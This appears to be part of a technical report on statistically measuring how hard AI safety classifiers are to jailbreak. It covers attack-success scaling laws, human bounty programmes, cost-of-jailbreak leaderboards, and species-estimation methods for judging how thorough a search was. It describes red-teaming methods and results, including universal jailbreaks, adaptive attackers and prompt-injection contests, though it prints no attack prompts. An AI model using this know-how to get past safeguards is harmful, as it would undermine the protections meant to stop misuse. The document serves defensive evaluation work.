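Halder and colleagues attribute the switch from a power law to exponential behavior to the safest requests. If some requests have a chance θ of a harmful answer that is arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and the power law continues. If even the safest requests have some minimum chance of a harmful answer, their chance of resisting every attempt falls exponentially, and μ measures how fast. The extra text caused this switch in Llama 3.2 3B, while GPT-Turbo-4.5, a stronger model, stayed close to a power law under attack.

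*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that the switch to exponential decline can instead come from the test set. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once the attacker has broken nearly all the others, the unbroken share depends on that request alone and falls exponentially. This happens even if the wider population of requests has no minimum θ. Biroli made 10,000 attempts at each of 400 requests and found that the unbroken share began falling exponentially sooner in smaller random subsets, as the argument predicts.

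In both accounts, an exponential fall requires a minimum θ above zero. They differ on whether that minimum is a property of the chatbot under attack or of the sample of requests, and a few hundred requests may be too few to tell. The difference matters to a defender because, if Biroli is right, harder requests outside the test set could take many more attempts to succeed than the curve suggests.

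Biroli also found that the exponent of the power law rises before the switch, from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred, so a forecast that keeps the early exponent will underestimate the attacker. His model replaces SABER's beta distribution with one that is close to log-normal. He fitted both to 100 attempts and forecast the unbroken share for up to 10,000. On two small Qwen models, his forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the beta distribution.

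### More capable attackers

The forecasts so far treat attempts as independent, but real attackers learn from their failures. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference this makes by giving the same model the same number of queries to a chatbot under two conditions. The model either made separate attempts or worked in sequence, where it could revise its attack after seeing each response. Working in sequence succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of queries. A curve fitted to independent attempts will therefore tend to underestimate an attacker who adapts.

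Attackers also differ in ability. In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 500 pairings of an attacking model with a target model. They first retrained the attackers not to refuse the task. Each attacker then had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. The attackers used two methods that revise the prompt in response to the target's answers, and Panfilov and colleagues recorded the better result.

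They measured general ability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. If the attacker scores a and the target scores t, the capability gap is

δ = ln[a/(1 − a)] − ln[t/(1 − t)],

and for a given target, the share S of requests that the attacker breaks roughly follows

ln[S/(1 − S)] = cδ + d.

The constants c and d differ between targets, with typical values of 1.5 and −0.7. With these values, the formula gives a success rate of 33% when attacker and target have equal scores. To forecast the success of human testers, Panfilov and colleagues assumed that a human would score 89.8%. Such a tester would succeed on 14% of requests against a target that scores 95%, and on about 1% against one that scores 99%. They concluded that human testing will become less effective as models surpass human ability.

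The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) employs experts to look for universal jailbreaks, which override a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart, but the experts still found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested.

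However, a model's general capability is a poor guide to how well it resists attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which people planted hidden instructions in material that AI agents would read. Participants broke all 13 models, and capability correlated weakly with robustness. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the more capable models, had the highest attack success rate per attempt, at 8.5%, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.5%. The contest used a different kind of attack from the one Panfilov and colleagues studied, so it is only an indirect test of their formula.

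In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably getting each of four leading models to assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and found an even wider spread, of more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack that FAR.AI ran, with no universal jailbreak found below an estimated $14,000. Differences in safeguards are a more likely explanation for the spread than differences in general ability. Panfilov and colleagues had already seen signs of this when three early Llama models resisted much more capable attackers and had to be left out of the general trend.

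So human testers are finding some models much harder to break, but the forecast may attribute to general ability an effect that is partly due to better safeguards. The exam score can also understate an attacker's skill. Panfilov and colleagues warned that special training might turn a weak model into a strong attacker, and GPT-Red, which Wallace and colleagues trained to attack other models, shows how much training can add. In scenarios from the contest, GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human attackers when limited to one attack. GPT-Red broke far more scenarios than either, and it beat GPT-5.5 even when both had the same number of queries.

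### When two success rates are comparable

People often compare attackers, or checkers, using attack success rates from different tests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many such comparisons are meaningless. Each rate estimates an underlying probability, and two rates are comparable only if those probabilities are comparable and the tests measure them accurately. In practice, the tests should draw the attacker's goals from the same distribution, count success over the same number of attempts, and judge the answers equally well.

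One published comparison of attacks on chatbots was unfair because one method had 392 answers to choose from for each request and the other had only one. The first method, which varies the chatbot's sampling settings, had a success rate of 89%. The second, GCG, which searches automatically for a string of text to add to the request, had a success rate of 31%. If each answer independently has just a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time.

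Chouldechova and colleagues then showed how much repetition can achieve without any attack method. They put 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B and sampled 50 answers to each at a high temperature, which makes the answers more random. The model gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, a single answer to each request gave 31%. That study also tested 17 attack methods on the same model, with about 50 attempts each. The best reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The judges weren't identical, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but a new attack method should clearly beat plain repetition before anyone credits the method for its success.

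A related experiment with 100 other requests shows the effect of spread directly. The average success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the success rate over 49 answers rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered θ for many requests but moved it away from zero for others, which could then succeed if the attacker kept trying.

Comparisons between public contests can mislead in the same way. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports success rates near 100% in an earlier contest, while the rates in the later contest described by Dziemian and colleagues were 0.5% to 8.5%. The later rates are shares of attempts, so the difference may not reflect much progress. An attacker with a 5% chance per attempt has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts at the same goal.

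The requests used to test a chatbot may be unsuitable. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities from the study of 17 attacks. Only one was a request that would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy if answered. Seven were borderline and two were harmless, so a high attack success rate on these requests is poor evidence that a chatbot is unsafe.

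Errors in judging can create a difference where none exists. If the true success rate is r, and the judge flags a share u of harmful answers and a share v of harmless ones, the expected result for single attempts is

ur + v(1 − r).

In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, half of the answers from each of two systems are harmful, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. It misses more harmful answers from the first system and wrongly flags more harmless answers from the second, so the measured rates of harmful answers are 46% for the first and 60% for the second.

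False alarms accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, a perfect checker will appear to fail on 63% of requests after 100 attempts at each. Real judges can be much less accurate. When Biroli had people review a sample of flagged answers from one Qwen model, they agreed with 14% of one judge's flags and 79% of another's. SABER treats the judge as part of the system whose success rate it forecasts, so its forecast can be accurate even if the successes it predicts are largely judging errors.

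### A curve for one attack method

SABER's forecasts also show why an accurate curve for one attack can be a poor guide to soundness. One attack on GPT-4.1-mini used ADV-LLM, a model trained to write strings that defeat safety training. From 100 attempts, Feng and colleagues forecast that 1,000 attempts would break 74.3% of the requests, and the true figure was 75.2%. More data on ADV-LLM would not have revealed that two other attacks would do better. Jailbreak-R1, a model trained to rewrite the requests, broke 99.97% of them with the same number of attempts and the same judge. Random changes to letters and capitals did worse than ADV-LLM on the first attempt, but overtook it by the fifteenth and reached 92.6% after 1,000.

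A curve of this kind estimates s(A,b) for one attacker A as the budget b grows. Even a good fit gives only a lower bound on the soundness error. A new attack method may do far better, as Albrecht and colleagues' method did against GMP's primality test.

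## Human attackers, timed searches and public contests

People invent many of the attack methods that automated tests later repeat, so developers also pay human testers to attack their checkers. The number of attempts is a poor measure of a person's effort, because one tester may submit hundreds of careless variations while another spends a day planning a single attack. Testers therefore often measure effort in hours or dollars and report how much an attacker needs before the first success.

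### Hours without a success

If a tester stops after 40 hours without succeeding, we know only that a first success would have taken longer than 40 hours. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored, and leaving it out makes the checker look weaker than it is. Suppose ten testers have up to 40 hours each, and three succeed, after 10, 20 and 30 hours. Those three took 20 hours on average. But the whole group worked for 340 hours, 60 by the three who succeeded and 280 by the other seven, which is about 113 hours per success.

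Dividing the number of successes by the total hours gives the best estimate of the discovery rate if that rate is constant. This means that every hour of work has the same chance of producing a success, whoever does the work and however long they have been at it. If the rate is λ per hour, the probability of no success in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound

λ = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T.

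This is the rule of three with hours in place of items. After 3,000 hours without a success, the upper bound on the success rate is one per 1,000 hours.

Suppose 100 attackers each spend 100 hours on the same checker. Their total is 10,000 hours, so the bound still allows about ten successes. To reduce that number to 0.1, the testers would have needed 300,000 hours without a success, which is 30 times the attackers' total.

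### Skill, learning and shared discoveries

The constant rate is a strong assumption, and people violate it in at least three ways.

Human attackers differ in skill. If the 3,000 hours came from ten people who worked 300 hours each, the test sampled only ten levels of ability. If we count each person's whole campaign as one trial, the failure of all ten is compatible with up to 26% of such people being able to break the checker. If the capable ones are quick, 100 attackers could produce about 26 successes instead of ten. The real attackers may also include people far better than anyone in the test.

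Human attackers learn as they work. If a person's discovery rate rises in proportion to the hours already spent, the expected number of successes grows with the square of the hours. If 300 people each work for ten hours and none succeeds, that result still allows up to 0.01 expected successes per person in ten hours, which becomes one per person in 100 hours. At that upper limit, about 63 of 100 attackers working 100 hours each would succeed at least once.

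Human attackers also share what they find. If each attacker succeeds at a rate of 0.001 per hour, 100 attackers working at the same time would reach their first success after about ten hours on average. If the finder publishes it, the other 99 can succeed within minutes. The time until anyone succeeds therefore matters much more to the defender than the average effort per attacker.

### The injury classifier

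The clearest early experiment on attacker effort came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a checker for a model that read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. The checker had to reject any continuation in which a character got hurt.

The researchers trained the first version on about 166,000 labelled examples based on fan fiction. Contractors then wrote injurious continuations that this version accepted, and the researchers added them to the training data. Two further rounds used automatic paraphrases and examples that contractors wrote with an editing tool. Every version trained on the same number of examples, so a larger training set can't explain the differences between them.

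The table compares the first version with the last. The misses come from a fresh sample of about 100,000 ordinary story excerpts, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The times are averages per successful attack, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Misses on ordinary data | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Time to fool the checker with the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
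| Time to fool the checker without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

On ordinary data, both versions had two misses in 2,447, which gives an upper bound on f(D) of about 0.26% for each. The sample was too small to reveal even a large change, since halving the true rate would have reduced the expected number of misses only from two to one. Measuring attackers' effort took far less labelling and showed a clear improvement.

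The times also show that a low f(D) gives little protection against deliberate attacks. Someone submitting injurious excerpts at random would need about 1,200 to get one past the checker, but a contractor without the tool needed 44 minutes. Even against the adversarially trained checker, a contractor with the tool could expect about 18 successes in an eight-hour day.

Neither measure can replace the other. A developer who looked only at misses would have concluded that adversarial training achieved nothing, and the doubling in time can't be used to estimate how often the checker fails in ordinary use.

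The times depend on who is attacking and what counts as a success. The contractors tended to find borderline cases, especially against the later versions. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more serious failures, partly because they searched differently. The project fell short of its original aim, which Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* describes as a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injurious continuation.

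### Anthropic's bounty and public demonstration

Anthropic organised a much larger search, in which nobody found a universal jailbreak. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested a chatbot with two added classifiers, one for the user's messages and one for the chatbot's replies. They gave testers ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to get answers to all ten, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The top reward was $15,000.

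Anthropic invited 405 people, and 183 actively participated over two months. Sharma and colleagues used usage logs and surveys to estimate that the participants worked 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). The participants submitted 113 reports, none of which contained a universal jailbreak. Nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions at the half-detail standard.

If successes occur at a constant rate, 4,720 hours without one give an upper bound of about one universal jailbreak per 1,600 hours. At the lower end of the interval, the bound is one per 1,100 hours. Zero successes among 183 people give an upper bound of 1.6% on the share of similar people who would succeed, but these people spent an average of only about 26 hours each.

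Several details affect how much the null result shows. The prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it achieved its soundness with completeness too low for any commercial service. One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a software error that let text through after the classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues excluded this report because the classifier had worked correctly. An attacker wouldn't care about the distinction, and counting the report as a success raises the upper bound to about one per 1,000 hours. The most successful reports also tended to exploit weaknesses in the automatic grading, so some of the partial successes were less useful to an attacker than their scores suggest.

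In February 2025, Anthropic opened a later version of the system to the public for a week, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. For five days nobody got through all eight questions. On the sixth and seventh days four people did, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. (The company's later summary, Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, places the universal jailbreak in a bug bounty, but the original announcement places it in the demonstration.)

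A tester who stopped after five days would have been badly misled. If the participants spread their hours evenly over the week, the five-day 3/T bound would have implied at most 1.2 expected successes in the remaining two days. At that rate, four or more would occur only about 3% of the time. The participants had probably learned from their earlier failures, and they needed time to work through eight questions. Anthropic also announced cash prizes on the third day, which may have attracted more effort or better attackers.

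The demonstration was easier than a real attack in some respects. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could have fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

One universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours and none in 4,720 are easily compatible with the same discovery rate, so the different outcomes don't show that the later version was weaker. The definition of success matters more here. The demonstration had one success per 3,700 hours if only the universal jailbreak counts, and one per 925 hours if each of the four people counts as a success.

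### Later versions of the same system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports bounties on four versions of the system, again with eight questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
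|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for messages and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| A cheap first classifier, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The rate falls from 19 to 5 per million, but the counts are small. If the first and last versions were equally easy to break, and 14 vulnerabilities fell at random across all the attempts on the two, the last version would have one or none about 15% of the time. For the last two versions, Anthropic also replaced four of the bounty questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave testers sample questions with marking guides. These changes should have made the search more effective, so the real improvement may be larger than it appears in the table.

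The third version shows the danger of relying on one group of attackers. Bounty hunters made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak, but experts outside the bounty found some using substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues mention the experts' finding only in a footnote, so it is easy to miss.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version, and the person who found its one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours. The total includes the time spent by unsuccessful testers. The 30 hours indicate how long a successful attacker needed, so that figure matters more to a defender who expects a few skilled attackers.

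Since nobody found a universal jailbreak in the production version, the 3/T bound is about one per 580 hours. This bound is weaker than the one for the 2025 prototype because testers spent less time on the production version. If two null results differ only in search time, they don't show that one checker is sounder than the other.

Anthropic now also runs a continuing bounty on its deployed systems, described in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. This helps with learning because testers can work on a system for longer than a contest lasts. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, the company also asks people to report universal jailbreaks they see on public forums, where shared discoveries are likely to appear.

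### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI's 40-fold increase in expert effort comes from tests of just two systems. An expert took ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak in the first and more than seven hours in the second. AISI attributes such differences mostly to the work developers put into safeguards.

The two times measure different kinds of work. In the ten-minute test, the expert used a flaw that was already public, so the figure excludes the time its discoverer spent finding it. The seven-hour test required a new jailbreak. The longer time is still an improvement for a defender, because an attacker would also have had access to the public flaw, but it partly reflects whether the developer had fixed a known problem.

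Two observations also give a very imprecise ratio. If the discovery rate is constant, each time is a single draw from an exponential distribution, and the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 1 to about 1,600. Other evidence, including the extra layers of safeguards that several companies had added, makes a large improvement believable, but the observed ratio of 40 could easily have been 10 or 200.

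### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI's comparison in July 2026 measured effort in dollars. To calculate the cost, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026) collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 fixed attacks. A program assembled 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced tester chose the other 500.

They tried the attacks on harmful requests in five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, they began with eight requests per field and dropped any attack that failed on more than half of them. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 requests, then tried those that again succeeded on at least half on the full set of 72. An attack was universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in any one field.

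| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The expert's choices raised the share of attacks that succeeded from 6.3% to 77% against Grok 4.5 and from 1.8% to 46% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The dollar figures assume a random search with FAR.AI's tools, so an attacker with the expert's experience would probably pay much less to attack either model.

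Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held", meaning that none of the 1,500 attacks worked on at least 75% of the requests in any field. An attack that worked on 70% of them would not have counted against the models. FAR.AI warns in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that this result is "not a certificate of safety".

The $14,200 is a censored value. The cost formula divides by the number of successes, so it has no finite answer when there are none. Timm and colleagues therefore replace the zero with three, following the rule of three, and the result depends on the size and price of the test. Every combination of model and field in which no universal jailbreak was found gets the same figure, including Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, so the figure can't be used to rank the models that resisted.

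Timm and colleagues interpret the figure as 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200. But the rule of three gives a lower bound on the average cost, and some attackers will succeed for less. If the average were exactly $14,200, an attacker searching at random would have a 39% chance of succeeding by the time they had spent half that amount. The pool of possible attacks also contains more than 100 million valid combinations. If the 1,000 random attacks were a uniform sample, 0.3% of the pool, or about 300,000 combinations, could still be universal jailbreaks even though the sample contained none.

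Errors in judging make the zeros less conclusive. Timm and colleagues compared their automatic judge with human labels on 600 responses and found that it missed 24% of the successful attacks overall and 33% of those in biology. If the biology rate applied throughout the main test, an attack that worked on every request would be scored as working on only about 67% of them, below the threshold. The judge can't always miss that many, because the same procedure found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3. Timm and colleagues argue that the errors don't change the ranking of the models, which is plausible given the size of the differences.

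The test also left out adaptive methods, which revise an attack in response to the target's behaviour. Timm and colleagues judged them too expensive to run at this scale, but noted that these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The $14,200 figure doesn't apply to an attacker who uses adaptive methods.

Stronger searches have found failures that earlier tests missed. In 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that twelve published defences failed under adaptive testing, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero. In February 2026, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues reported an automated method that succeeded against strongly defended systems. Timm and colleagues excluded this method, among others.

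## Measuring how thorough the search was

A search that finds nothing is evidence of soundness only if the same search would probably have found a flaw in an unsound checker. The number of attempts or hours isn't enough to establish this, as the late successes in Anthropic's public demonstration showed. Testers can learn more from how often the search still turns up something new, how much independent teams' findings overlap, and whether the search finds a deliberately hidden flaw.

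### Counting what has appeared only once

Ecologists who sample insects in a rainforest want to know how many species they have missed. Böhme (2018) pointed out in *STADS* that software testers have the same problem. The attacker there is a fuzzer, a program that generates test inputs automatically, and a "species" might be a path that an input takes through the tested program. For an AI model that grades proofs, a species could be a kind of error, such as a missing case or a circular argument, combined with a way of hiding it.

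A long search meets the common species many times and some of the rare ones only once. A species that has appeared exactly once is a singleton. The Good-Turing estimator, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking Enigma codes, uses singletons to estimate the probability that the next attempt will belong to a species not yet seen:

singletons / attempts.

*Forking* (2026) gives the identity behind this formula. Let pᵢ be the probability that an attempt belongs to species i. After n independent attempts, species i is still unseen with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected probability of all unseen species together is

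Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

Species i appears exactly once in n attempts with probability npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all species gives the expected number of singletons, and dividing by n gives

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹,

which is the expected probability of the unseen species one attempt earlier. With thousands of attempts, the difference of one hardly matters.

Suppose 5,000 attempts to fool a checker all fail, and 12 kinds of attack appear exactly once among them. The estimated chance that the next attempt is a new kind is 12/5,000, or 0.24%, so a new kind should appear after about 417 more attempts.

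Böhme turns this into a limit on undiscovered errors. We can divide each species into attempts that the checker accepts and attempts that it rejects. The checker has accepted nothing so far, so every species of accepted attempt is still unseen, and their total probability can't exceed that of all the unseen species. The division leaves the number of singletons unchanged, so 0.24% is also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next attempt will succeed.

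The 0.24% is an estimate, not a confidence bound. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a theorem that bounds the error of the Good-Turing estimate for any distribution of species. For 5,000 attempts and 95% confidence, the theorem allows an error of about 7 percentage points. The actual error is usually much smaller, but the count alone doesn't guarantee that.

If the attempts are independent, the rule of three already gives a 95% bound of 0.06% on the chance of success, which is both lower and better supported. The Good-Turing estimate is useful because it can distinguish between searches that have the same bound. Suppose a second search also made 5,000 failed attempts but had 2,000 singletons. Its bound would be the same, but it was still producing a new kind of attack on two attempts in five. An attacker who concentrates on an untried kind is therefore a much greater worry after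 the second search.

### A week of testing an image library

Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read images. The fuzzer caused no crashes. A second formula estimates the total number of paths by adding f₁²/(2f₂) to the number found, where f₁ is the number of paths seen exactly once (singletons) and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice.

| Time | Inputs | Singletons | Seen twice | Chance that the next input takes a new path | Paths found | Estimated total |
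|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 70 | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 4,944 | About 6,400 |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 42 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | About 5,100 | About 5,200 |
| 7 days | 973 million | – | – | – | 5,392 | 5,408 |

The rate of discovery fell roughly tenfold between 12 and 24 hours. A tester who looked only at the time since the last discovery would have concluded that the rate had risen, because the last new path was found 18 minutes before the 12-hour mark and 31 seconds before the 24-hour mark.

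The estimates of the total were less reliable. After a day, the formula implied that the fuzzer had found about 98% of the paths it could reach, but by the end of the week the fuzzer had found more paths than the estimated total. The true share after one day was at most about 94%.

### What the generator cannot produce

These estimates apply only to inputs the generator can produce. Böhme gives the example of a fuzzer that never generates inputs above a certain size, used on a program whose only vulnerability requires a larger one. The discovery curve will flatten even though the vulnerability has not been found. Similarly, an attacking model that writes only in English may run out of new attacks without testing how the checker handles Welsh.

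The tester also has to decide which attempts count as the same species. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies Good-Turing estimation to the conditions that machine-learning systems encounter in use, treats this choice as a key step. If every differently worded attempt is its own species, all 5,000 are singletons and the estimate is 100%, whereas grouping them all into one species leaves no singletons and gives an estimate of zero. A useful classification separates attempts that the checker might treat differently, which is hard before anyone knows how the checker fails.

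In *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018), Böhme answers an objection to this approach that Rushby raised in 1992. Rushby argued that engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour is continuous, while software can behave completely differently on two nearly identical inputs. Böhme replies that the statistics don't assume continuity, and that typical programs don't resemble the counterexamples people construct. This is a fair defence for accidental bugs, but attackers construct counterexamples deliberately. In the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the singletons of the model that never wrote "python" would not have revealed that the word fooled the checker.

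Kaur tried to measure coverage directly by comparing AdvBench and HarmBench with ordinary users' messages. The gap between the benchmarks and the messages was about the same whether Kaur represented the texts by weighted word counts or by a neural network's encoding of their meaning. When Kaur compared whole collections, the benchmarks were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the users' messages (0.014 to 0.020). Kaur concludes that both benchmarks draw on a narrow, partly redundant region of possible attacks. The distances support "narrow" better than "redundant", since two redundant collections should be closer together.

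The comparison doesn't cover real attacks, and similar wording is a poor guide to how a checker will behave. Angell and colleagues found that simple rewording could greatly raise a chatbot's chance of giving a harmful answer. Even if the test prompts were worded much like real attacks, passing the tests would be only weak evidence that the checker could handle those attacks.

### Searches that learn

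The Good-Turing derivation assumes that each species keeps the same probability throughout the search. AFL violates this assumption by design. It keeps inputs that reached new parts of the program and generates variations on them, which makes neighbouring parts easier to reach. In 2018, Böhme found that the estimates still worked reasonably well for AFL and improved as the campaign went on.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, later found that estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk in adaptive campaigns. An engineer relying on them might have to run a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk. The probability of finding a particular error rises as the fuzzer learns, but the count of singletons reflects the whole campaign, including the period before the fuzzer had learned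 much.

The estimate can also be too high when each species is a small piece of the program's code, because a single input can then belong to many species. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, illustrate this with an imaginary program that has a long, rarely visited branch. The first input to enter the branch adds about a thousand singletons at once, and after 100 inputs the Good-Turing estimate is 10.21, though a probability can't exceed 1. They instead count the inputs that contain at least one singleton. Three of the 100 do, so their estimate is 3%. On eight real programs with a non-adaptive fuzzer, the new estimator's median error was a fifth of Good-Turing's. Jailbreak prompts could cause the same problem, because one long prompt may combine several new tricks.

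The correction doesn't solve the problem of adaptive searches. When Lee and Böhme tested three estimators on 24-hour adaptive campaigns, one gave estimates that were at least 100 times too low for every program and typically more than 2,000 times too low. Estimates from the other two, including their own, were typically about 70 and 30 times too high.

Some researchers have proposed waiting until the number of singletons falls to the number of species seen twice, at which point the effect of learning should be small. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) presents a plan to test this proposal on programs whose reachable code is known in advance. After a day, the libjpeg-turbo campaign had 95 singletons and 42 paths seen twice, so it had not reached that point.

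Trained attackers and skilled people also adapt. A flattening discovery curve can show that their current approach is becoming exhausted, but the estimated chance of a new discovery could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction.

### Overlap between teams

Suppose two teams search the same checker separately. The first finds 20 flaws, the second finds 15, and 10 flaws are on both lists. The second team therefore found half of the first team's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws, there are 30 in total. The teams found 25 different flaws between them, so about five remain.

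This method is capture-recapture. Biologists use it to count animals by marking the ones they catch and seeing how many of the marked animals turn up in a second catch. With n₁ and n₂ finds, of which m are shared, the estimated total is

n₁n₂/m = (20 × 15)/10 = 30.

Chapman's version, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, corrects for small samples and gives 29.5 here. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) applies it to links in a citation graph.

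The overlap also gives an estimate of how thorough each team was. The second team found half of the flaws the first team found, and the first team found two-thirds of the second's. These shares are often more useful than the total number of flaws, because they help to interpret the next search by the same people.

If neither team finds anything, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Testers can then apply the method only to results short of a full success, such as partial jailbreaks, or to flaws in an earlier version.

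### When teams think alike

The calculation assumes that the flaws the first team found are no easier for the second team to find than the ones the first team missed. Suppose the checker really has 60 flaws, of which 30 involve familiar tricks and 30 involve tricks that neither team would think to try. If the teams independently find 20 and 15 of the familiar ones, they will have about 10 in common. These are the same data as before, so the estimate is still 30, which is half the true number.

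The estimate can also be too high. If the teams divide the work and search different places, they may share only two flaws, which gives an estimate of 150. If they share 10 flaws but recognise only five of them as the same flaw, the estimate doubles to 60. Ecologists have a similar problem with genetic sampling, where laboratory errors create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, measured how much damage shared blind spots can do. The task was to estimate how many actions AI agents had taken when every log was incomplete. In the main experiment, two logs lost records during the same outage. The 95% confidence interval from these two logs contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs, and the estimate was too low by 54 actions on average. Theodoro then added a record of a different kind, the state in which the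 agents had left their environment. The interval then contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs. (Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults. Counting them all as failures would give 269 of 300, or 90%.)

Two teams with the same training and tools are like the two logs. Adding a third similar team would help much less than adding one that works differently. AI models may be especially poor substitutes for independent teams because they share many errors.

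A poor estimate can also look precise. In one of Theodoro's simulations, actions that the third record couldn't capture were a fifth more likely to go missing from the logs. The 95% intervals contained the true value only 19% of the time, but they were barely wider than before. Checking the conditions for a reliable estimate therefore requires examining how the teams or logs work, because the estimate doesn't show when those conditions fail.

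Software engineers have used capture-recapture since the early 1990s to decide whether a document needs another inspection. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared several versions of the method using real inspections of requirements documents. The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, they could be far too low, and no version was accurate enough. The paper recommended a version that allows some defects to be harder to detect than others. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also found that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults, and improved it with a correction based on past experience.

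An estimate from two teams of testers is therefore better treated as a rough minimum. The checker probably isn't ready if the estimate implies that many flaws remain, but an estimate near zero may only mean that the teams share the same ideas.

### Hiding a flaw on purpose

A tester can measure a search more directly by planting flaws and counting how many the search finds, a method software engineers call fault seeding. Suppose the tester plants 20 flaws, and a team finds 16 of them along with eight natural ones. The team's detection rate is 80%, which suggests that there are 10 natural flaws in total and that two are still undiscovered. If the team had found 16 planted flaws and no natural ones, any natural flaw of similar difficulty would have had a one in five chance of being missed.

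*CascadeLedger* (2026) uses injected faults to compare ways of auditing cascades, in which several language models handle a task in stages. Checks on the recorded events alone found 66.5% of the faults. Rerunning the system from a small sample of points raised this to 98.4%, and rerunning it from every eligible point raised it to 99.8%. Without the injected faults, a clean report from the weakest audit would have looked the same as one from the strongest.

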